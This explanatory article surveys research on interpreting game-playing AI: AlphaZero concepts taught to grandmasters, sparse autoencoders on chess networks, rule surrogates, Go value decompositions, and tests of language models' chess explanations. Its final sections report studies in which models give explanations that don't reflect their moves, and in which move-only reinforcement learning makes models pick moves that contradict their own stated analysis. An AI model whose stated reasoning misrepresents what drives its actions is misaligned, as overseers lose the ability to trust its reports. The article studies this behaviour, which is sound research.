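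1. The player chose a move in each puzzle and wrote down the reasons for it.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including repeats. The researchers never named or described a concept, or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

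| Player (names withheld) | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The journal version lists +6 for the fourth player, which would be right for a score of 7 of 16. Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). One player accounted for five of the eleven extra solutions.

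Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so these results, with a net gain of eleven puzzles, require a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain could still be more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is not the most likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

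The players liked the puzzles. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one found a position "very complicated", even by professional standards.

### Provoking a pawn before giving up the queen

In one puzzle, White is about to play the ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which develops a bishop and supports the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5 instead. Black can drive the bishop away with the h-pawn, and it then retreats to e3 anyway. The extra move seems only to have brought Black's pawn from h7 to h6, but AlphaZero's line shows how that helps White.

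After the bishop's retreat, Black castles and the players exchange knights on d4. On move 12, White's queen captures the black pawn left on that square. Black's remaining knight then moves to g4, which opens a diagonal for a bishop to attack the queen. White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and recaptures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six. White still stands better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king exposed, but the sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

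The Lichess post adds a more ordinary reason for the bishop move. After 9.Be3, Black can get a good position by exchanging knights on f3, playing the other knight to h5 and then pushing the f-pawn. That push is weaker once Black's pawn is on h6.

In a second, very different-looking puzzle for the same concept, White plays the quiet 21.Qd2 and some moves later sacrifices the b-pawn, although White's king stands right behind it on b1. The grandmaster wrote that Qd2 stops a knight move, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square for a later push of the b-pawn, but that aiming for that push is "not natural". On this concept, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

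Schut and colleagues describe both examples as a quiet move that improves the pieces and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common or what makes them a distinct concept for AlphaZero. To investigate, they graphed how the new vector relates to vectors for known concepts. The graph linked the concept to White's space and to recapturing pieces, which fits both puzzles but would also fit many other positions. A reader could not use this description to predict when AlphaZero would play such a move.

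### What the players may have learned

The study had no control group. All four players saw AlphaZero's solutions for the concepts the researchers later tested them on, and nobody attempted both sets of puzzles without a lesson or after a lesson on something else. A comparison of that kind is needed to test whether a program meets Donald Michie's criterion for machine learning, which requires it to teach people more than they would learn from studying the raw examples.

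Practice with the puzzles could explain part of the gain. In these positions, even a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred another move, so the natural move is often wrong. After a dozen of them, a player may start to distrust their first idea and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players routinely search for ideas that aren't obvious, which should make them harder to prime than weaker players. That may be true, but these players missed three-quarters of the first set, so their usual habits left plenty of room for improvement.

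Kramnik may also have needed less teaching than the others, since he had already studied AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues. The published scores are anonymous, so nobody outside the project can check this.

A crossed design would deal with most of this, even with four players. Each player would learn half of the concepts and then solve new puzzles for all of them. A larger improvement on the studied concepts would mean that the player had learned something about them, while equal improvement on studied and unstudied concepts would mean that the player had just become more willing to try odd moves.

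The Lichess post raises a different doubt, suggesting that strong players often know the idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. The queen sacrifice, for example, wins or loses depending on one pawn. A grandmaster may understand how to provoke weaknesses and still fail to calculate that this weakness makes the sacrifice work. On this view, the puzzles measure calculation as much as knowledge, and scores could rise because the players learned which lines to spend more time on.

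Schut and colleagues deliberately gave no verbal definition. They argue that any description has to use existing words, which will make a new concept sound like an old one, and that chess players normally learn from puzzles grouped by theme. This approach works for teaching, but without a definition there is nothing to compare the players' understanding with. The players' notes might show whether they converged on the same idea, but the researchers have not released the individual solutions, for privacy reasons.

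Lomasov and colleagues also note that the search was limited to standard chess. It is an open question whether these concepts also help in the shuffled variant, Chess960.

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They have shown that the world's strongest players can give better answers after seeing examples selected through a network's activations. The experiment is not enough to show that those players acquired AlphaZero's own concepts.

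### Sparse autoencoders

Schut's method produces one vector at a time, from one preferred line. A sparse autoencoder breaks down all of a layer's activations at once, also without labels. It has a large learned set of features and rewrites the activations for each position as a combination of a few of them. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the simplest form:

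**f** = ReLU(W₁**h** + **b**₁)

**ĥ** = W₂**f** + **b**₂

Here **h** holds the activations, **f** says how active each feature is, and **ĥ** is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activations while using as few features as it can. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Afterwards, a researcher collects the positions in which a feature is most active and tries to work out what they share. With a probe the human label comes at the beginning, and here it comes at the end.

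Board games are convenient for checking whether these features mean anything, because a program can compute the true state of the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses board-game models to measure the quality of sparse autoencoders. Several researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of Othello games, and found features for board states and moves. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) extends this work by comparing the autoencoders with linear probes in every layer. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to an agent that learns tasks governed by rules hidden from it but known to the designers.

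### Sparse features in a chess transformer

The most detailed work on chess is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), who studied Leela Chess Zero without search. They used two relatives of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder approximates what one block of the network computes from its input, using only a few active features. Lorsa does the same for the attention heads. Together they cover the whole network's computation, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point.

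Three chess players looked at the positions that activated each unit and rated their consistency from 1 to 5, without knowing which kind of unit it was. Transcoder features scored 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's individual neurons 2.05, so the features are much easier to interpret than the neurons. The raters also found the features fairly simple, with average complexity scores of 2.25 and 2.54.

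Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule for each of the selected features and tested it on many positions. Precision is the share of a feature's activations where the rule holds, and recall is the share of the rule's cases in which the feature is active.

| What the feature seems to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
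| A square that the player's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A check that wins a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| The target of the enemy queen's threat of mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The rules work very well for pieces and their movements and less well for tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, in which several features split what people regard as one concept. That can't explain a precision of 67%. A third of the time the feature is active, there is no mating threat by the researchers' rule. The feature may mark something close to a mating threat that chess players have no name for, or the rule may describe mating threats poorly.

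Lin and colleagues also test these features causally. They remove a feature's contribution from the activations, run the rest of the network, and record how the probability of each move changes. They do the same for pairs of features and map which ones feed into others.

Lin and colleagues tried this on a position where White can checkmate at once with Qxh7. The network gave this move only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7. The map showed the network moving information about White's bishop on d3 to h7, where the mate depends on the bishop, and taking account of a black rook on f7 that defends along its rank. Lin and colleagues trace the low figure for Qxh7 to features for the defensive duties of the pawn on g2, which seem to be weighted too heavily and favour a more cautious move. They present this as a possible cause of the network's blind spots. It resembles the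 caution that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found in Leela's last layers, though a single position is weak evidence of a general tendency.

All the features in the table have ordinary chess names because Lin and colleagues could write rules only for what they recognised. Their training data also makes new concepts harder to find, because its 800 million squares, equal to 12.5 million full boards, came from games that people played on Lichess. Schut's search for new concepts instead favoured positions that human games don't contain.

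*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders* tries to combine the two approaches. It applies autoencoders to Leela and, like Schut and colleagues, compares the best line of play with inferior ones. A shared set of features could then cover many plans, without solving a separate problem for each position. A person would still have to work out what each feature means from examples.

### Concepts that come with a definition

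In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) avoid that last step by not using the network's activations. Their method, BinProp, has a language model propose concepts as short Python functions that return true or false for any position, so each concept has a definition from the start. They run every proposal on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as winning for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as losing. "Ahead in material", for example, holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. They keep a concept if the two percentages differ by more than one point and the concept doesn't largely repeat an existing one.

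To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp compares positions that arise after each and picks the concepts that best separate the two groups. But a concept can separate them by accident. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" did so despite having little to do with White's advantage. Press and Golubev catch such cases with "nearby negatives", positions from the same line in which the player later made a weaker move and lost the advantage. Black still has the pawn on d6 in those positions, so the pawn doesn't explain the advantage. Schut's constraints guard against accidental fits in a similar way, since some of the inferior lines share their first moves with the preferred one.

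The score for a concept is its lowest accuracy on three groups of eight new positions: good ones, bad ones and nearby negatives. Concepts requested directly from Anthropic's model Fable 5 averaged 0.031. BinProp raised this to 0.296, the best result among the eight language models tested, all of which improved. That is still low, since tossing a coin for every position would average about 0.35. The comparison is a little unfair to BinProp, because positions from one line resemble each other and a real concept tends to hold in all of them or none, so getting one group wrong can reduce the score to zero. Even so, most of the concepts BinProp selects don't reliably separate good continuations from bad ones.

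Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices (margin of error 48.5% to 70.9%), so the preference may be due to chance. It was stronger on questions where the players agreed with one another.

Press and Golubev do not claim to reproduce the engine's reasoning, and the concepts they found are mostly familiar. Material advantage and the bishop pair appear in most models' collections. The more distinctive concepts include enemy pieces tied down to passive defence and a bishop shut in by its own pawns, both of which any good chess coach would recognise.

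## Writing a strategy down as rules or a program

The concepts that Press and Golubev found have exact definitions, but a player also needs to know what to do when a concept is present. A rule provides this by joining a condition to a move or a goal. A set of rules that imitates an agent's choices is a surrogate, a simpler, readable model fitted to the agent. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary, the list of conditions that the rules may use, such as "this piece attacks that square".
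2. Collect positions together with the moves that the agent chose in them.
3. Search for short rules in that vocabulary that lead to the same moves.
4. On new positions, measure how often a rule applies, how often its move matches the agent's, and how long the rules are.

This needs no access to activations, so it works for any agent whose moves are available.

### Perfect play without reasons

Chess endgames are a good place to start because there can be a perfect player to imitate. An endgame database gives, for every position with a few given pieces, the fewest moves the stronger side needs to win against the best defence (Sadikov and Bratko, 2006, *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*). A program that looks up its moves there never makes a mistake, but the database contains no explanation of why those moves work.

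Strong players found it hard to learn from the perfect play of endgame databases. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat a database within 50 moves, with his queen against its rook. The win takes at most 31 moves with best play, but Browne failed at his first attempt. He studied the endgame and won a rematch on exactly the fiftieth move. With a bishop and knight against a lone king, the win can take 33 moves, and Guid, Možina and colleagues note in *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames* that even grandmasters have failed to find it.

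Researchers therefore tried to make programs find the rules. In inductive logic programming, a program receives positive and negative examples and some basic definitions, and looks for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. *First-Order Induction of Patterns in Chess* (Morales, 1992) used this method to learn chess patterns, which people had mostly supplied in earlier work. Imperial College London's *Learning rules from chess databases* describes an attempt whose basic definitions cover only the distance between two files or two ranks and which of the two comes first. Its preliminary results stop at positions won in five moves, although a king and rook can need 16 moves to checkmate a lone king.

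A small vocabulary can express familiar ideas in a form that players won't recognise. For example, chess players studying endgames are commonly taught that two kings are "in opposition" when they face each other with one square between them. In this vocabulary, that becomes a file distance of 0 and a rank distance of 2. A player reading a rule with ten such conditions has to work out what they mean together.

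### Michie's criterion

Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence in Edinburgh, thought a learning program should be judged partly by what its user can understand. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) adds intelligibility to the usual aims of making stored information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver. Michie called the range that people can work with the "human window". A database that nobody can memorise and a search that nobody can carry out in their head both lie outside it.

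In 1988 Michie set out three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion requires that people learn more from the program than from the same data alone. AlphaZero by itself meets only the weak criterion. A set of rules too long for anyone to use meets the strong criterion but not the ultra-strong one.

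Researchers tested the ultra-strong criterion in 2016 with cognitive science students in Osnabrück. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a fact about chemical reactions and asked 22 students to work out the rule from examples. Only one succeeded, and the other 21 averaged 1.76 out of seven on questions about the relation. Those 21 then read the rules that a logic program had learned from the same examples, and did significantly better on an equivalent test.

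This shows that a rule found by a machine can help people who couldn't find it themselves. However, the students had all studied logic programming and had only four short rules to read, far fewer than a strategy for a whole game would need. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters examples without any written rule, so their study doesn't show whether a rule would have helped.

### Eleven rules for a difficult endgame

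Ivan Bratko's group in Ljubljana looked for rules that people could learn. Sadikov and Bratko automatically split an endgame into stages with different objectives, and derived a separate way of scoring positions for each stage. A tree search uses these scores to choose moves. They wanted the program to reach its goals reliably, as an expert does, even if it took longer than necessary.

The tutoring program that Guid and colleagues presented in 2013 teaches the bishop-and-knight endgame with at most 11 rules. Each rule gives a goal to pursue under certain conditions. The goal must be reachable within a fixed number of half-moves, and a search engine checks whether the student's move keeps it reachable. The researchers set this number before they derive the rules, and they can adjust it to the student's skill because it affects how complex the rules become.

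The rules can be this short because a student can depart from the database's moves many times and still win. Perfect play takes at most 33 moves and the laws of chess allow 50, so a student has at least 17 moves to spare. According to Guid and colleagues, even a student who reaches each goal by the slowest route will give checkmate in time.

It is less clear how much of this strategy came from the database, because a teacher works with the algorithm to derive the rules, and the rules also contain the teacher's knowledge. A pilot experiment with students and a review by experienced chess trainers gave encouraging results, but Guid and colleagues left a full evaluation of the tutor to future work. The rules would meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion only if students who learned them outperformed students who spent the same time with the database.

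### What a shorter surrogate gives up

In most games, players don't have 17 moves to spare, and a shorter surrogate usually agrees with the agent less often. These invented figures show a typical pattern on new positions:

| Number of rules (invented figures) | Positions where a rule applies | Agreement in those positions | Agreement in all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 90% | 11% |
| 3 | 45% | 80% | 36% |
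| 10 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 60 | 98% | 85% | 83% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, because the surrogate offers no move when none of its rules applies. The single rule would look like the best surrogate if only the third column were reported. At the other extreme, a surrogate with one rule for each position would agree perfectly on the positions used to fit it, but it would be another database and wouldn't apply to new positions.

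One way to choose is to minimise

share of positions without agreement + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the four surrogates score 0.90, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.77, so the one with 10 rules is best. With λ = 0.001, the one with 60 rules is best. The value of λ depends on how many rules a reader can remember and use, so we can't determine it from the agent's play.

### The fork as a rule

Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, express chess strategies as logical rules that connect a position to a move. They illustrate the format with the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. A move is a fork under their rule if:

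- it leads to a new position
- in that position, the moved piece attacks an enemy piece on one square
- it also attacks an enemy piece on another square
- the two squares are different

Suppose White has a knight on d5, and Black has a king on e8 and a rook on a8. Moving the knight to c7 attacks both, so the rule applies, and White wins the rook after the king moves. If Black also has a queen on d8, the rule still applies, but the queen can take the knight.

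A further condition, that no enemy piece attacks the knight's new square, would exclude the bad move but also a good one. If a white bishop on f4 protects c7, Black loses the queen by taking the knight. The rule therefore needs an exception for when the knight is protected, and another for when the protecting bishop is pinned.

Krishnan and colleagues wrote the fork rule from the chess literature and don't present it as something their program learned. To learn rules, they used an inductive logic programming system called Popper, with moves players had chosen as positive examples and moves they hadn't chosen as negative examples. They changed Popper so that it proposed only legal moves and discarded rules that never applied or reproduced too few of the players' moves.

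The rules were learned from 1,297 moves in online games between beginners and tested on another 100, so they describe beginners' play, not a strong engine's strategy.

Two of the measures are

coverage = positions where the strategy applies / all positions

divergence = average over those positions of Σ σ(a) · d(a, a*)

where a* is the player's move, σ(a) is the probability that the strategy gives to move a, and d is the distance between the two moves according to a chess engine. Krishnan and colleagues measured distance once with Stockfish 14 and once with Maia-1600, a network that imitates human players.

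In an invented example, a strategy applies in 4 of 100 positions, so its coverage is 4%. In one of the four, it gives equal probability to the player's own move, at distance 0, and to another move at distance 1.2, so that position contributes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If the other three contribute 0, 0.2 and 2.0, the divergence is the average, (0.6 + 0 + 0.2 + 2.0) / 4 = 0.7.

A low divergence means little without the coverage, because a strategy that applies only once can easily have zero divergence. A low divergence also doesn't guarantee that the strategy chooses the same moves as the player, since an engine may rate two moves as equally good. Krishnan and colleagues therefore also report accuracy.

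Using Stockfish to measure distance, the learned strategies imitated the beginners better than random moves did. The results appear only as histograms, so it is hard to say how much better. Random play is also an easy baseline to beat because many random moves give away a piece. A rule that simply favours captures could come closer to a beginner's choices than random moves do.

Krishnan and colleagues suggest judging a model's readability by its size and the number of separate ideas in it. They ran no test with human learners, and leave to future work whether the strategies improve anyone's play.

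Their chess rules choose one move at a time. A program with loops and conditions can also express a plan, such as "keep moving until you reach a wall, then turn left". In a second experiment, Krishnan and colleagues trained a transformer on 50,000 programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving an agent around a grid, and had it write new ones. The transformer's programs earned a higher average reward than those of LEAPS, an earlier method, on four of six tasks, tied on one and did worse on one, though all four gains were within one standard deviation of LEAPS's results. The transformer had a clearer advantage in the number of programs it tried, which was at most 63 for each task, compared with 295 to 30,278 for LEAPS.

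These programs solve tasks rather than imitate an existing agent, so the experiment shows that a computer can find readable strategies, but not that it can extract them from an agent. A later section covers programs fitted to the play of language models.

### Which stones matter in Go

Go players talk about shapes, but listing all the useful ones in advance would be difficult. Two studies from Shanghai Jiao Tong University therefore started from the stones instead.

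Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AlphaGo*, studied the value network of ELF OpenGo. They trained "student" networks to predict its output from only part of the board, using four overlapping 13 × 13 regions and nine overlapping 10 × 10 regions. Another network decided how much weight each region should get:

value ≈ α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

Here y is a student's estimate and α is its weight in the current position. For each region size, the researchers found the region whose weighted estimate changed most after a new move. They then traced which stones in that region affected the estimate in combination with the new stone, and combined the results with a similar map for the full value network.

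Four-dan Go players marked how strongly each stone was related to the new move. The similarity between their marks and the method's was 0.3633 on a scale from 0 to 1. If this measure is defined in the usual way, the two sets of marks shared about 53% of their total weight. The players rated the method's maps 3.7 out of 5 on average.

Ling and colleagues did not compare their map with a simple one that marks the stones nearest the new move, which might also have matched the players fairly well. The student networks are no easier to read than the original network, and people had to supply the reasons. For example, the players explained that one black stone mattered because it worked with the new stone to escape. Their map could be right that the stone mattered even if ELF OpenGo valued it for another reason.

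Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, split the output of KataGo's value network into contributions from groups of stones. They convert White's estimated chance of winning into log odds, called v, then remove stones from the board and record how v changes. The contribution of a group S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every group T contained in S

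where |S| is the number of stones in S, and v(T) is the value when only the stones in T remain. The plus and minus signs remove whatever smaller groups already account for. In this invented example, the three stones are all white:

| Stones on the board (invented figures) | Value v | Contribution of exactly this group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
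| A and B | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The contribution of all three stones as a group is 1.6 − (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4) + (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) − 0 = 0.6. All the contributions add up to 1.6, which corresponds to a winning chance of about 83%. Removing C lowers White's total by 0.7, of which 0.1 comes from C alone and 0.6 from the group of three.

The contributions would add up correctly for any function of the stones, even a random one, so a correct sum alone isn't evidence that KataGo relies on such groups. Finding that a few groups account for nearly all of the value would be evidence.

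Zhou and colleagues also allow contributions that appear when at least one stone in a set is present. Ladder breakers are an example, because any one of several stones can save the group caught in the ladder. Using both kinds of contribution, they tested ten stones at a time, five of each colour, and left the rest of the board unchanged. Ten stones require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 evaluations, and each additional stone doubles the number.

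The researchers made several adjustments to get a simple result, so some of the simplicity comes from their choices and not from KataGo. They divided the value between the two kinds of contribution so that their total size was as small as possible. They let each value shift by up to 0.38, enough to turn an even game into a 59% chance of winning. They also corrected for boards with many more stones of one colour, and tried an extra penalty on groups of six or more, because large groups seldom recur in other games. More than 90% of the contributions were then small, but a position typically still needed 100 to 250 of them.

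To get something people could learn, Zhou and colleagues looked for sets of stones that occur together in several groups. They scored each set T by

φ(T) = Σ (|T| / |S|) · I(S), summed over every group S that contains T

In the example, A and B together score 0.8, which is all of their own 0.4 plus two-thirds of the 0.6 from the group of three. The researchers chose 50 such sets by hand, with guidance from professional Go players.

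The professionals, who were also co-authors, could make sense of some scores. In one game, adding a white stone to a set lowered the set's score for White, and they agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other scores conflicted with their understanding. One set of four stones scored 1.34 in White's favour, but replacing one stone changed the score to 1.71 in Black's favour.

This could be something KataGo has learned that Go players haven't noticed, or it could be an artifact of the method. Removing stones creates positions that almost never occur in games, and KataGo's estimates may be poor there. A useful next step would be to test whether the strange sets predict KataGo's evaluations of new positions. Zhou and colleagues compared the sets with the professionals' judgement but didn't test whether anyone played better after learning them.

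### How surrogates fail

A surrogate can't describe a difference that its vocabulary leaves out. In the puzzle where AlphaZero gives up its queen, the sacrifice works if Black's pawn is on h6 but fails if it is on h7. If the vocabulary includes the number of pawns but not their squares, both positions get the same description, and more examples won't help the surrogate distinguish them. Researchers can detect such gaps by looking for positions that the surrogate treats alike but the agent plays differently.

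A large, ready-made vocabulary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) proposes 428 concepts for explaining agents in Ludii, a system that can run many board games. Their names are close to the terms players use, but the concepts mainly describe the games, including their equipment, rules and typical length. They could help describe the kinds of move an agent makes, such as captures by jumping, but they do little to explain why one capture is better than another.

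Even with an adequate vocabulary, the rules can need too many exceptions, as began to happen with the fork. Each new rule then covers only a few positions. Because the added rules describe individual cases, they keep improving agreement on the positions used for fitting but not on new ones.

The hardest failure to notice is a rule that predicts the right moves for the wrong reason. Someone might explain AlphaZero's 7.d5 with the rule "give up a pawn to open the long diagonal". But if Black was also behind in development whenever the diagonal was available in the games used to fit the rule, AlphaZero may have been responding to that instead. Only positions where one condition holds without the other can reveal the mistake, as with probes for concepts that occur together.

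## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons explain its moves

Researchers can describe an agent by fitting rules to it. A language-model player, which receives the game as text and answers with a move, can also give its own reasons in the vocabulary that chess players use. If those reasons explained the moves, asking for them would be the easiest way to extract a strategy.

### How a language model produces a move

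A program first writes the position as text. Many programs use Forsyth–Edwards Notation, a single line that lists the pieces row by row and gives the side to move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) uses a grid of letters and dots instead. The prompt then asks for a move in a fixed format, such as "e2e4" for moving a piece from e2 to e4.

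The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. No step checks the move against the rules of chess, so it may be illegal.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they give a move. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so this reasoning can affect the move, but an explanation written afterward can't. Models can also play without writing any reasoning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1700 Elo for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model that just predicted the next move. When a model does reason, it need not do so in English. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that reasons only in chess moves before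 choosing one.

A language model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it chose a move, because it has read a great deal of human commentary and can produce some for any move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues used this ability to make training data. They gave language models a move, the continuation that a chess engine expected and the resulting change in the engine's evaluation, and asked for an explanation. The models were therefore explaining a judgement that the engine had made. One sample explains fluently why Black shouldn't push a pawn to g6, but falsely concludes that Black ends up with less material.

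*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), which a later section covers, looks for a good move, correct supporting lines and coherent prose. An explanation can have all three without reflecting how the model chose its move, so judging its quality doesn't establish whether the stated reasons explain the move.

### Guessing the move from the explanation

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move it is supposed to justify. The test has four steps:

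1. Give a language model a chess puzzle and ask for a move and an explanation.
2. Remove the names of moves and other direct references to the move from the explanation.
3. Give the position and this masked explanation to a second model, the guesser, and ask which move the explanation is about.
4. Count how often the guess matches the move that the first model chose and, separately, how often it matches the puzzle's solution.

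Parfenova calls the result move recoverability:

recoverability = correct guesses / explanations

She used 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess, with difficulty ratings from 500 to 2000, and asked for explanations in three styles: brief, step-by-step calculation, and teaching. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the explanations for the main test and also guessed moves from them. It guessed the chosen move in 38% to 40% of cases, depending on the style, and the correct move in 6% to 9%. The calculation prompt produced much longer explanations, but they did not make the move easier to guess.

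GPT-4.1-mini was guessing its own choice, and it might well pick the same move again from the position alone. Its rate near 40% looks respectable for positions with many legal moves, but Parfenova doesn't report how often the model repeats its move without the explanation. When other models guessed, the rate fell to 7–8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 6–10% for Qwen3-32B. The masking was also incomplete. In a check of 60 explanations, 57% still contained words about promoting a pawn, and in a simple pawn ending such a word can nearly reveal the move.

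### What the explanation adds to the position

Parfenova therefore ran a control on 50 of the puzzles that varied what the guesser could see. Each puzzle had three explanations, so each percentage is based on about 150 attempts.

| What the guesser sees | Llama-3.3-70B: chosen move | Llama-3.3-70B: correct move | Qwen3-32B: chosen move | Qwen3-32B: correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
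| Explanation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 11.3% | 73.7% | 11.3% |

Llama found the chosen move 7 times from the position alone and 11 times with the masked explanation, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It found the move 102 times with the unmasked explanation, mostly because that explanation named the move.

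The explanations may have been too vague to single out a move, as "activate the king" would be in most endgames. The guessers may also have been too weak to use them. When Llama-3.3-70B had to solve the 200 puzzles itself, it gave a legal move in only 7% of its answers and the solution in 0.5%, so it would get little from a remark about the opposition. In the control, Llama often gave no readable move, and Parfenova counted those answers as failures. Among readable answers, it found the chosen move 9% of the time from the position and 17% with the masked explanation, still far below the 78% it reached with the unmasked one. A strong human player might recover much more from the same text.

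Many of GPT-4.1-mini's moves had no sound reason for an explanation to reveal. Depending on the style of explanation, only 42% to 59% of its answers were legal moves and 7% to 9.5% were correct, but it wrote explanations for the illegal moves too.

### Explanations from the wrong puzzle

An explanation that says little about a move can still influence one. Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rank every legal move in the 50 puzzles by how likely it was to write that move next:

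score(move) = log p(first token) + log p(second token) + …

Each probability depends on the position, the explanation and the tokens already written. Given only the position, the model ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of the puzzles in the brief-explanation group. When Parfenova added a brief explanation taken from another puzzle, the share fell to 26%. For calculation-style explanations, it fell from 40% to 22%, and for teaching explanations from 36% to 30%, a difference of only three puzzles.

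The puzzle's own explanation, with every hint about the move removed, made no reliable difference to the rank of the correct move. The text that clearly changed the ranking was about a different board. This is good evidence that written reasoning can affect moves, but here it did so by distracting the model. Testing a passage of the same length about cooking would help to show whether the chess content caused the effect or whether any irrelevant text would have the same effect.

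Familiar chess terms were no better as a guide to whether a move was correct. In pawn endings, Parfenova checked whether each explanation mentioned an expected motif, such as promotion or the opposition. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the chosen move from 55% of the explanations that mentioned one and 26% of those that didn't, but the moves in the first group were correct only slightly more often (14% against 11%). In rook endings, the chosen move was easier to guess when the explanation mentioned a motif (52% against 40%), but it was correct slightly less often (9% against 14%). A term like "passed pawn" helps a reader guess which move the writer has in mind, even when the move is bad.

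A model can also choose the correct move and explain it wrongly. In a small pilot with pawn endings from a book, a model chose the correct move, h4, but explained that it begins a winning plan, when the position is a draw with best play.

Recoverability is only a proxy for faithfulness, as Parfenova acknowledges. A model could choose a move by habit and then give a false reason that describes the move so precisely that anyone could guess it. A model could also report its true reason and score poorly, because "I wanted to keep the rook active" might fit six different moves. The models in her study play far worse than the strongest models of 2026, so her percentages are weak evidence about the stronger ones.

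### When better moves come with worse reasons

Models trained to reason before they move are harder to judge, because their reasoning comes early enough that it could affect the move. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning still matched its move after the model had learned to play better.

The researchers first trained two eight-billion-parameter models to imitate 10,000 written analyses. Each analysis compares three candidate moves, gives each one's win rate and a continuation, and recommends the move with the highest win rate. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning in two ways. One rewarded only the strength of the final move. The other also rewarded the accuracy of statements that a program could check, such as claims that a move captures a piece or win rates that could be compared with the engine's.

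| Model | Training | Correct move | Chosen move has the highest win rate in the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for the move and the analysis | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for the move | 54.1% | 31.2% |
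| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for the move and the analysis | 54.5% | 98.5% |

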